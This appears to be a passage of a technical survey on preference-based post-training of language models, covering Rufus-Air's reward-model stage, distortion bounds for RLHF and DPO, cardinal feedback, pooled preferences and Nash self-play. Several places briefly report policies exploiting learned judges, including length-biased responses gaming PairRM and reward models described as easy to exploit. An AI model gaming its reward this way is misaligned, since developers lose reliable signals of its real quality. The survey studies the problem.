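Giving a judge written criteria doesn't remove its other preferences. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states in its subtitle that "hidden traits travel through a judge's scores". A judge works best when someone can write down what a good response requires and the judge can tell whether a response meets those requirements.

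### Rufus-Air

Amazon's Rufus-Air is a detailed recent example of a pipeline that keeps a conventional reward model. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for any one token. They trained it in eight stages:

1. supervised fine-tuning
2. reasoning
3. programming
4. following instructions
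5. general use of tools
6. programming with tools
7. searching for information
8. training against a learned reward model

Every stage after the first uses reinforcement learning. Programs compute the rewards for reasoning and programming, and a language model with a rubric grades instruction following. The last stage targets open-ended quality. The earlier stages had made the final responses longer without making them correspondingly more useful, and none of them included an explicit check of those responses for harmful or incoherent content.

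For this stage, Chang and colleagues used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model. They chose it over DPO so that the rewards would apply to the policy's current responses instead of a fixed set of pairs, but they did not run DPO for comparison. They also reduced the scores of overlong responses that had a positive reward.

The team considered prompts from several preference datasets and reported three failures:

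- Unfiltered prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset damaged other abilities, especially programming and following instructions. The team responded by removing examples with missing, empty or otherwise defective responses.
- Prompts from HelpSteer3, a more varied dataset, were hard for the reward model to score reliably. The reward rose slowly, and scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.
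- Prompts that involved complex instructions or tools were unsuitable because the reward model couldn't judge whether a response had met all the constraints.

The HelpSteer3 result also shows that tests on existing pairs can mislead. The reward model separated that dataset's chosen and rejected responses by an average of 6.7 points, compared with 4.2 for the Helpful and Harmless dataset. Yet the Helpful and Harmless prompts worked better in training, where the reward model had to score new responses.

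The final run used 75,815 filtered prompts from the Helpful and Harmless dataset, but not the dataset's human preference labels. It produced large gains on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses with those of an older GPT-4.

| Arena-Hard v2 test | Before the last stage | After the last stage | Official GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 83.1% | 89.1% | 55.0% |
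| Creative writing | 38.6% | 53.0% | 60.3% |

Scores on the other benchmarks the team monitored during this stage changed by at most 1.3 points. The results show that an 8-billion-parameter reward model can improve a much larger policy in a short run on suitable prompts. A language model judged the benchmark responses, so the results don't show that people preferred the new ones. The team also tracked the reward model's scores on Arena-Hard prompts during training, so the benchmark was not completely separate from development. In creative writing, Rufus-Air still trails the version of GLM-4.5-Air that the base model's developers trained.

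Chang and colleagues put this stage last because a learned reward is especially easy to exploit, and training against it for less time gives the policy less chance to exploit it. Instruction following came earlier, even though a language model judged it, because the policy was already close to the desired behaviour and had little room to exploit the judge. Later stages can still undo earlier gains, since every stage changes the same weights. Chang and colleagues say that this order worked but that they haven't shown it to be the best.

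### How the published recipes combine these methods

In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia had also trained against a reward model after training on verifiable tasks, to improve behaviour in conversation. The recipes differ more in whether they use DPO and what kind of judge they use for open-ended responses.

| Recipe | DPO stage | Rewards from programs | Judge during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
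| Tülu 3 | Yes, on pairs labelled by GPT-4o | Yes | None |
| *Olmo 3* (reasoning model) | Yes, on pairs labelled by model size | Yes | General language model |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | No | Yes | Separately trained generative reward model |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | No | Yes | The policy itself, using rubrics |
| *Rufus-Air* | No | Yes | Rubric judges, then an 8-billion-parameter reward model |

These recipes are all for open models, and companies that keep their models closed may work differently. Chang and colleagues complain that even for open models, most published accounts leave out the details another team would need.

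DeepSeek and Nvidia no longer apply every reward to a single model. Each company trains more than ten specialists, using whichever rewards suit each subject, and then trains a final model to imitate them on responses that it writes itself. Researchers call this on-policy distillation. For each token, Nvidia's version uses the reward

log(specialist's probability) − log(final model's probability)

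Like DPO's implicit reward, this is a log-ratio between two language models and needs no reward network. A learned judge can still influence the final model through the conversation specialist, which Nvidia trained against the generative reward model.

Distillation worked well where the final model already wrote roughly the right kind of response. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, it closed 90% of the gap between Nvidia's final model and the specialist. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it closed only 17%. Nvidia's developers think the specialist had learned lines of reasoning that the final model rarely produced, so the specialist had few useful attempts to score.

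## What comparisons leave unspecified even with one consistent judge

A separate reward model can sometimes learn more from the same preference pairs than DPO does, but neither method can learn what the pairs don't contain. Even if one person labels every pair without making a mistake or changing their mind, the labels show only which response to each prompt is better, not by how much. When a model can't improve on every prompt at once, deciding which prompts to prioritize requires knowing how much better one response is than the other.

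### What pairs can identify

According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), if comparisons link all the items together, they determine the scores in a Bradley–Terry model up to one constant. Preference pairs link responses to the same prompt but never responses to different prompts, so the data leaves one constant undetermined for each prompt.

This constant does no harm, because it changes every policy's average reward by the same amount. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that two reward functions rank all possible policies in the same order exactly when

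reward 1 = a × reward 2 + b(prompt)

Here b can differ between prompts, but a must be the same positive number for all of them. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but doubling only the rewards on medical questions can change which policy is best, because those questions then count twice as much relative to the rest. Error-free choices reveal only the order of the responses to each prompt, which is the same at any positive scale.

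### When the scale matters

The order of the responses is enough for a policy that can give its best response to every prompt. With a KL penalty, the scale of the reward also affects how strongly the policy favours the better response, but not which response it shifts towards. This is because, as Lamparth and colleagues note, multiplying the reward by a positive number has the same effect on the best policy as dividing beta, the penalty's weight, by that number.

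The scale matters much more when a model has to trade prompts off against each other, for example when it can't tell three prompts apart and must respond the same way to all of them.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for behaviour A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Reward for behaviour B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Judge's choice | A | A | B | |

A wins two of the three comparisons, but B has the higher total. If B were ahead by only 0.1 on the third prompt, A would have the higher total, even though the judge's choices would be the same.

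DPO picks the wrong behaviour here. Its loss is lowest when the implicit rewards give A a two-thirds chance of winning, which requires a reward gap of 0.69. If the reference model uses both behaviours equally and beta is 0.1, the trained policy uses A 99.9% of the time. A separate reward model doesn't help. It may be able to distinguish the prompts and learn a reward gap for each, but the labels don't indicate that the third gap should be larger than the other two. If the three gaps are equal, reinforcement learning also favours A.

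A developer who knew that the third prompt mattered more could include its pair three times, and DPO would then favour B. The comparisons don't contain that information, so the developer would have to supply it.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the best available model if it learns only which response is better. Their proof uses two models and two prompts, with one model better on the first prompt and the other better on the second. Two developers could agree on both of those judgments but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would produce identical labels, so any algorithm would give them both the same model, which would be the wrong model for one of them.

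The theorem makes no assumptions about the algorithm, so it applies to both two-stage RLHF and DPO. Each developer has a single consistent preference, so the theorem also doesn't depend on combining different people's views.

To see whether such trade-offs occur in practice, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples had a higher loss than at the start. Some of these increases may be failures to generalise rather than trade-offs, since the model didn't train on the examples.

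### Training as an election

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, ask how large the loss can be. They assume that pretraining gives a model a set of circuits, each a way of answering queries, and that later training changes only the routing. To route a query, the model converts it into an internal representation and uses that to choose a circuit, possibly at random. There are far more queries than circuits or representations, so queries that need different treatment often share a route.

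This is a simplification, but some evidence supports it. Zhao and colleagues cite findings that base models already show reasoning behaviours and that reinforcement learning on a single example can work well.

They then compare training to an election. The circuits are the candidates and the queries are the voters, and each query ranks the circuits by how useful their answers to it would be. Queries that share a representation are like an electoral district, because they all get the same winner or the same lottery among candidates. In voting research, distortion is the best achievable utility divided by the utility a method achieves.

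The main theorem is that for any pretrained model and any training algorithm, some utility function makes the distortion at least of order √m, where m is the number of circuits. This holds even if the comparisons are unlimited and error-free and the algorithm can request them during training, so better sampling can't remove this lower bound.

A simplified version of the proof shows where the loss comes from. Suppose a model has 100 circuits and one representation for all queries. The queries form ten equal groups, each with a different top-ranked circuit. However the algorithm sets the routing probabilities, at least one of these ten circuits gets a probability of 10% or less. Suppose the queries in that circuit's group get a utility of 1 from it and almost nothing from any other circuit, while every other query gets about 0.01 from every circuit. These utilities are consistent with the rankings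 the algorithm was given.

- The trained model's average utility is at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019.
- Always using the neglected circuit would give 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109.

The trained model does worse by a factor of at least 5.7. The factor would be about 51 with 10,000 circuits and 100 groups. The algorithm can't avoid this loss because the rankings don't show which group has the most at stake.

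The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that every algorithm does badly on some objective, but that objective may not be one that developers usually have. The loss also depends on the model being unable to tell the groups apart, since a model that recognised each group could send that group to its favourite circuit. Nobody knows how many circuits a real language model has in this sense, so the theorem doesn't predict how large the loss would be for any particular model.

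### Backtracking

Zhao and colleagues argue that comparisons are especially likely to suppress robust ways of reasoning, such as backtracking, where a model stops to check its work and try again. In the three-prompt example, behaviour A could be answering directly and B backtracking. Backtracking wastes a little effort on the two easy problems but leads to the right answer on the hard one. A model that doesn't know in advance which problems are hard does better overall by always backtracking, even though backtracking loses most of the comparisons.

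Reasoning models seem to backtrack indiscriminately. Zhao and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Pro to classify the backtracking in DeepSeek R1's answers to ten problems, and most of it served no purpose.

They also tested how a judge treats backtracking. They took 50 questions from each of two benchmarks, MATH and LiveBench, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate several answers to each question. They then looked for pairs of correct answers in which only one used backtracking, and asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to choose between them.

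| Instructions to the judge | Direct answer preferred, MATH | Direct answer preferred, LiveBench |
|---|---|---|
| Modelled on InstructGPT's | 78% | 52% |
| Short request for the better response | 94% | 70% |

These pairs matched a short direct answer with a long backtracking one. When the team used the shortest answer of each kind, the judge still preferred the direct answer in 56% to 78% of pairs, so length wasn't the only reason for the preference.

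The experiment only partly supports the argument. Both answers in every pair were correct, so it left out cases where an answer wins because backtracking corrected a mistake, and a real preference dataset would contain some of those. The judge was a language model, and the team didn't train a policy on its choices. The results show that a judge can penalise unnecessary backtracking, but not that preference training reduces useful backtracking overall.

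### Whether inconsistent choices reveal strength

Real choices are not perfectly consistent, and this inconsistency might supply the missing information. Someone who picks a response 51% of the time seems to care less than someone who picks it 99% of the time. In the three-prompt example, a judge who followed the Bradley–Terry model would choose A about 52% of the time on each of the first two prompts and B 73% of the time on the third. With enough repeated labels, a reward model could recover the gaps of 0.1, 0.1 and 1, and reinforcement learning would favour B. DPO would too, because A would win only 44% of all the comparisons.

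Inconsistent choices can therefore solve the problem, but only if the link between utility and choice is known and is the same for every prompt. Zhao and colleagues show how much depends on the link by comparing two versions of the Bradley–Terry model, where u is the utility of a response:

- exponential scores: P(A preferred to B) = exp(u_A) / (exp(u_A) + exp(u_B))
- linear scores: P(A preferred to B) = u_A / (u_A + u_B)

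The exponential version is the usual one, and earlier proofs that RLHF can find the best policy rely on it. It allows an algorithm to recover differences in utility, whereas the linear version allows it to recover only ratios. Under the linear version, utilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on one query produce a 90% preference, and so do utilities of 0.009 and 0.001 on another, although the first pair is 100 times as large. Zhao and colleagues prove that the distortion can then be at least of order m. This is larger than √m because the second theorem allows some queries to matter far more than others, while the first holds even when the utilities for each query add up to 1.

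The two versions predict the same choices if the reward r in the usual formula is the logarithm of u. They differ only in whether a policy should maximise the average of r or the average of u, and no number of comparisons can show which is right.

The usual version has a further ambiguity. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) points out that choices depend on rewards divided by a temperature, which measures how random a person's choices are. Doubling both the rewards and the temperature leaves every choice probability unchanged. This is harmless if the temperature is the same for every prompt, but a person may choose more carefully on some prompts than on others.

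Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studies that problem with the formula

log-odds of choosing A = default + attention × true reward gap

The default covers habits such as favouring a familiar format. If the default is zero, a 51% preference could mean a true gap of 0.04 with an attention of 1, or a true gap of 4 with an attention of 0.01. In the second case the difference is large but hard to notice, as might happen when a fluent answer contains a subtle medical error. If the judge in the three-prompt example had an attention of 0.05 on the third prompt and 1 on the others, the apparent gaps would be 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, and A would wrongly come out ahead.

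More labels don't solve this, because Xing proves that any reward function can reproduce the observed choice probabilities exactly, given suitable values for attention and the defaults. Uneven attention can even reverse the ranking of responses to a single prompt. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the judge picks A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. The judge picks the better response more often than not in every pair, but the Bradley–Terry model that best fits these choices ranks B above A.

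It is hard to tell how common this is. Uneven attention can produce circular patterns that no single score can represent. In 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, Xing found that circular patterns made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected from chance. However, the votes came from many people and different prompts, which can also create such patterns.

### How the dataset affects the apparent strength

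Most datasets have only one label per pair, so they don't show directly how often a person would choose each response. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) explain in *ResponseRank* that a reward model can still learn something about how strong a preference is, because a neural network tends to give similar rewards to similar responses and so combines evidence from many pairs. But if a dataset compares poems only with poems and code only with code, it gives no basis for comparing a poem's value with a program's.

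The apparent strength also depends on how developers collect the pairs. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that if the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two separate sources, the Bradley–Terry reward is

log(probability under the chosen source / probability under the rejected source)

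Olmo 3's pairs fit this description, since one model writes the chosen responses and a smaller one writes the rejected responses. Suppose that for one prompt the larger model uses bullet points 90% of the time and the smaller model 30%. The fitted reward gap in favour of bullet points is then 3.0. Suppose that for another prompt the larger model gives the right dose of a medicine 95% of the time and the smaller model 80%. The gap in favour of the right dose is then only 1.6. Formatting gets the larger gap because it distinguishes the two models better, although the dose matters far more.

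### Asking people how much better a response is

Ordinal feedback records only which response is better, while cardinal feedback also records by how much. Whitfill and Slocum collected cardinal feedback by asking five labellers how much they would hypothetically pay to replace the worse response with the better one. The labellers provided more than 25,000 values for prompts from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, and said this took about 6% to 10% longer than ordinary labelling. The researchers divided each labeller's values by their standard deviation to put them on a common scale.

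A reward model can learn to predict these amounts, and Whitfill and Slocum prove that with enough accurate data this approach always finds the best available model. They also give a version for DPO, called CDPO:

loss = (implicit reward of chosen − implicit reward of rejected − amount)²

This resembles IPO's loss, but the target is different for each pair. Using cardinal feedback therefore doesn't require a separate reward model.

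The researchers' clearest experiment has the same form as the three-prompt example. Two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which they preferred both on each prompt and overall. DPO and CDPO each trained a single number, the share of weight given to one model over the other. CDPO favoured the model that the labeller preferred overall in 90.3% of 401 trials, compared with 83.3% for DPO. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%. Comparisons alone were usually enough, but the amounts helped in most cases where the methods disagreed.

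In a second experiment, a reward model supplied the exact reward gap for each pair and then scored the trained policies. CDPO's improvement over the starting model was about 50% larger than DPO's. This shows what cardinal feedback could achieve if it had no errors, but people can't give feedback that accurate. On a small set of shared examples, Whitfill and Slocum's labellers agreed with one another only about 67% of the time.

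The third experiment trained Mistral-7B on the real payment data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sorted the test pairs by whether the responses differed mainly in substance or in style.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Favours the preferred response, differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
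| Favours the preferred response, differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better on the pairs that people valued most and worse on matters of style, as the theory predicts. But both methods were close to chance on the unweighted test and won few comparisons on Arena-Hard, so this is weak evidence that cardinal feedback would improve a strong model.

Whitfill and Slocum also argue that their data contradicts the Bradley–Terry model because the amounts aren't logistically distributed. This doesn't follow, because the model assumes that the randomness in each choice is logistic but doesn't specify how reward gaps vary from one pair to another.

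Signals of preference strength that are easier to collect have had mixed results. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models to give larger gaps to pairs with stronger preferences, using three measures of strength from MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per pair. Using agreement among the annotators raised accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary Bradley–Terry training. Using the annotators' own ratings of a preference as slight or clear raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and using response times didn't help.

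Developers may not need cardinal feedback for every pair. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting-theory result that a number of ratings proportional to (log m)² is enough to stop the distortion from growing with m. They suggest asking labellers to flag especially bad responses, or to call a comparison a tie unless one response is much better. Some developers already have scores they don't use. For example, GPT-4o scored the responses in Tülu 3's preference data, but standard DPO uses only which response in each pair scored higher.

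## What comparisons leave unspecified when people disagree

Even when a single judge chooses consistently, the choices don't show how much better one response is than another. Most preference datasets also pool choices from many people, and standard training doesn't account for who made each one. If these people want different things, the fitted reward may not match any one person's preferences, and the response it ranks highest may not be the best for them on average.

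### A reward that fits nobody

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the person described by a pooled reward a "mythical user". In their analysis, each real person follows a separate Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(k × (u(A) − u(B)))

Here u is a person's utility for a response, between 0 and 1, and k measures how strongly differences in utility affect people's choices. Suppose k is 5. Response A's utility is 0.4 higher than response B's for 60% of people, and B's is 1 higher than A's for the other 40%.

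| Share of people | Utility of A | Utility of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 0 | 88.1% |
| 40% | 0 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Everyone | 0.24 | 0.40 | 53.1% |

Response A wins about 53% of comparisons, although response B's average utility is 0.16 higher. A reward model fitted to the pooled choices scores A 0.12 above B. On the reward model's scale, the larger group prefers A by 2 and the smaller group prefers B by 5, so the fitted difference is far from both groups' preferences.

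With a beta of 0.1 and a reference model that produces both responses equally often, two-stage RLHF and DPO would both answer A 78% of the time. If training used the average of everyone's rewards, B's reward would be 0.8 higher than A's, and the policy would answer B almost every time.

The logistic function causes the error because it flattens at both ends. If the smaller group preferred B by only 0.5, its members would still choose B 92% of the time, down from 99%, so their choices barely reflect how much they care. With a k of 1, their choices would be noisier but would better reflect how much they care, and B would win 53% of the comparisons.

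### Why both methods follow the Borda score

When there are more than two responses, the pooled reward ranks them by Borda score. A response's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a response drawn at random from the comparison data.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that a reward model ranks responses by Borda score, meaning their average win rate, if it can assign any score to each response and has unlimited data. If a response wins more often than its reward predicts, raising the reward lowers the loss. When the loss is at its minimum, each response's predicted average win rate therefore equals its actual one. The predicted win rate rises with the reward, so the rankings by reward and by Borda score must match.

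DPO minimises the same loss, so its implicit reward ranks responses the same way. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) also proves this. Without a KL penalty, either method would put all the policy's probability on the response with the highest Borda score. With a penalty, that response's probability grows by a larger factor than any other response's.

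Borda scores favour compromises. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally large groups, whose rewards for summaries of different lengths are as follows:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but win 50.3% of comparisons against each alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this tendency to favor compromises could help explain why tuned models can feel like "the safe average". The effect is small here, since with a beta of 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the policy would write medium summaries 36% of the time, up from 33%. Training on the average reward instead would lower that share to under 2%. Some people might still prefer the compromise because only a medium summary gives every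 group something.

The ranking also depends on which responses happen to be in the dataset, which is harder to defend. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising one response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of two others, even though nobody's preferences change. The team also tested 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using rewards estimated from people's answers. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. Language models make this problem harder to avoid because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, they can produce many near-copies of one answer.

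Developers sometimes take a majority vote on each pair before training, which discards even more information. In the example with two groups, every label would favour A, and the data would not show that 47% of choices went against A.

### How much average utility pooling can cost

Distortion can also measure this loss, with utility averaged over people instead of queries. In the two-group example, always answering A has a distortion of 0.40/0.24, or about 1.67. Gölz and colleagues look for the worst distortion over all possible populations, given unlimited comparisons.

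They prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below the following value if each person makes only one comparison:

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

This is about k/2 when k is large. It is 1.08 for a k of 1 and 2.53 for a k of 5.

The proof uses a population in which every response wins half its comparisons. Suppose k is 5 and about 20% of people get a utility of 1 from one special response and nothing from any other. The remaining 80% get 0.1 from every response except the special one. The small group's strong preference and the large group's weak one cancel out in the comparisons. The special response has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08, but the comparisons don't show which response is special. With many responses to choose from, a method will almost certainly miss it and get an average utility about 2.5 times lower.

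If each person makes several comparisons, a method could in principle find the special response by looking for people whose choices form a consistent pattern. But the limit still applies to RLHF and Nash learning, an alternative that trains on win rates instead of rewards.

| Method | Worst distortion, no KL limit | Worst distortion, with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about k/2 | At least about k/2 |
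| Nash learning | About k/2 | About k/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about k, at most of order k² | Can grow exponentially with k, or without any bound |

The unbounded case requires a dataset in which the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. In this analysis, DPO has the same distortion as RLHF because the policy can represent any distribution.

A KL limit can make matters worse because it may rule out the response that most of the comparisons were about. The following example, with a k of 5, uses the same construction as Gölz and colleagues' proof:

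| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Chance of beating C | 3.2% | 3.6% | – |

If nearly all the comparisons involve C, the reward model learns about A and B mainly from how often each beats C, and it ranks B above A because B beats C more often. This ranking would do no harm if the policy could answer C. But if the reference model writes A and B equally often, and C so rarely that the KL limit prevents the policy from switching to it, RLHF moves the policy towards B. B has less than a sixth of A's average utility, and people comparing the two directly would choose A 71% of the time.

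In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues showed in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the responses in the dataset and those the reference model writes. For RLHF with rewards clipped to limit extreme scores, the distortion in a representative case is of order k × B, ignoring logarithmic factors, where B bounds the log of the ratio between a response's probabilities in the dataset and under the reference model. When the two distributions match, the distortion is of order k, which is the best possible up to a constant.

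This result makes the 2025 bounds a much weaker argument against RLHF. It also gives developers another reason to collect comparisons of the reference model's own responses. Even then, neither RLHF nor DPO can avoid distortion of order k.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed, drops the assumption that each response has a score. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes two steps:

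1. Developers fit a preference model to the comparisons. It reads a prompt and two responses and predicts the chance that the first one wins.
2. They search for a policy whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other allowed policy.

Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two language models, in which the model whose response people prefer wins. Neither model can do better by changing only its own strategy. The method doesn't assign a reward to a single response, but it still needs a separately trained judge.

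A preference model can represent circular preferences, which can arise when people's preferences are pooled, even if each person's are consistent. Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this pattern, and the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are all equal. Without a KL limit, the Nash policy uses each response a third of the time, because a policy that always answered A would lose to one that always answered C.

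*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a preference cycle becomes almost certain as the pool of annotators grows. The proof assumes a particular model of preferences and does not show how much the cycle matters. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Xing analysed, circular patterns were only slightly stronger than expected by chance.

Gölz and colleagues' guarantee for Nash learning doesn't depend on cycles in the preferences. The Nash policy must win at least half the time against every policy within the KL limit, including the one with the highest average utility. It can do that only if its own average utility isn't much lower. In the example with A, B and C, Nash learning would use the direct comparisons between A and B and favour A.

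The Nash policy would not fix the two-group example, where A wins 53% of comparisons, because it would always answer A. A preference model records how often a response wins, not how much the losing side cared. If people would choose their least favourite response over their favourite only 1% of the time, k is about 4.6 and the guaranteed distortion is 2.34, which means the Nash policy would have at least 43% of the best possible average utility. This guarantee covers only the population as a whole, so a particular group could do much worse. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies whether the same guarantee can hold for several groups at once.

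### Self-play in practice

Finding an exact equilibrium for a language model is impractical, so developers approximate it by having the policy compete against its own earlier version. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, call their method SPPO. The policy writes five responses to each prompt, and PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compares them with one another. Training then moves the policy towards

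log(new probability / old probability) = η × (win rate − ½)

where η sets the size of the step. A response that wins more than half its comparisons becomes more likely, and one that wins fewer becomes less likely. SPPO sets a separate target for each response, which should discourage the likelihood displacement that DPO's loss allows.

Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 for three rounds with SPPO and with repeated rounds of DPO and IPO, using PairRM as the judge each time. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.

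| Method | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 17.1% | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% |
| Repeated DPO | 17.1% | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% |
| Repeated IPO | 17.1% | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% |

Another team's model, trained with three rounds of DPO and the same judge, scored 26.4%, so part of SPPO's lead over DPO may come from tuning. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SPPO raised the win rate from 22.9% to 38.8%. These results support SPPO's loss more than they support the use of general preferences, since the experiments didn't test whether circular choices affected them.

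Removing the scalar reward doesn't prevent over-optimisation either. In the third round, PairRM ranked the IPO policy's responses above SPPO's, although the IPO policy did worse on AlpacaEval. The IPO policy's responses had become much longer, and Wu and colleagues think the policy was exploiting PairRM's bias towards length.

Practical versions can differ greatly from the theory. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) reimplemented Direct Nash Optimization, another self-play method. In its practical form, a language model rates every response numerically, and training uses the DPO loss on pairs whose ratings differ widely. Each response again has a single score, so the labels for a prompt can't be circular. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the theory's guarantees don't apply to the practical method.

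Three rounds of training raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%. However, GPT-4o supplied example responses, rated the policy's responses and judged the final test, so some of the gain may reflect GPT-4o's own preferences. In a separate set of runs, removing its example responses was one of three changes that each lowered the score by 6 to 10 points. SPPO ended below the starting model in the same study, but Tsai and colleagues had tuned only the learning rate and drew no conclusion from the result.

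Self-play may also fail to try enough different responses. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that standard iterative versions can perform exponentially worse as the KL penalty gets weaker. They propose a version that explores deliberately.

### What information about labellers adds

Developers who want to serve people well on average need to know more than which response won each comparison. In the two-group example, A wins 53% of the time, but B has the higher average utility. If everyone instead preferred A by 0.025, A would still win 53% of the time, but it would also have the higher average utility. Anonymous choices on that pair look the same in both populations. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons.

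Comparisons also limit which ways of combining people's rewards make sense. A person's choices determine their rewards only up to an added constant, so adding a constant to one person's rewards shouldn't change which policy is best. Rules that maximise the worst-off person's reward fail this test. Suppose one person gives A and B rewards of 3 and 1, and another gives them 0 and 1. The lowest rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B, so the rule picks B. Adding 5 to both of the second person's rewards changes none of that person's choices, but the lowest rewards become 3 for A and 1 for B, so the rule picks A. The average favours A by 0.5 in both cases.

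Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards pass the test, and they treat the equal-weight average as the natural choice. They accept that giving more weight to disadvantaged people is a legitimate social decision. But the equal-weight average implicitly gives more weight to people who choose more carefully, because it measures rewards by how consistently people choose.

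A developer who knows that two labels came from the same person can estimate how much people differ, even without knowing who that person is. In the two-group population, a person who compared A and B on two occasions would give the same answer 87% of the time. If everyone had the same slight preference for A, the figure would be 50%.

Shirali and colleagues use such linked labels to correct DPO's predicted choice probability:

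corrected prediction = σ(average gap) + ½ × σ″(average gap) × variance of the gap between people

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. In a small simulated task with three groups, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise that the average reward ranked lower, while the corrected version favoured the right responses. The correction is only an approximation and can fail when people disagree strongly. In the two-group example, the true chance of choosing A is 53%. Ordinary DPO would predict 31% from the correct average reward, and the corrected version would predict 79%.

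Labels from one person in each group for every pair provide enough information to learn the average reward exactly. A modified DPO loss can do this using only the pairs on which everyone agrees, because the odds that they all choose A, rather than all choosing B, are exactly e raised to the sum of their reward gaps. But this can discard most of the data. If one group favours A by 2 on the reward scale and an equally large group favours B by 5, their labellers would agree only 12% of the time, and the method would discard the rest of their labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any direct loss of this general kind must discard every disagreement to find the best policy.

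Separate reward models let a developer use all the data. The developer can fit one to each group's choices, average their scores and use the result to relabel the preference pairs for DPO, but this requires knowing which group each labeller belongs to. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) presents a way to recover the direction of the average utility without identifying the groups or training a model for each, though it needs extra assumptions about how people's preferences vary.

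Shirali and colleagues tested their exact method with Llama-3-8B on conversations relabelled by three simulated groups that preferred long, short or medium-length text.

| Training labels | Reward model agrees with average reward | DPO's implicit reward agrees |
|---|---|---|
| One random group per pair | 89.6% | 67.4% |
| Unanimous labels | 93.9% | 71.7% |

Unanimous labels improved both DPO and the separate reward model by 4.3 points. The reward model led DPO by about 22 points with either kind of label, so the choice of judge mattered more here than information about labellers. But length is unusually simple to judge, and real disagreements may behave differently.

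### How much people's wishes for AI differ

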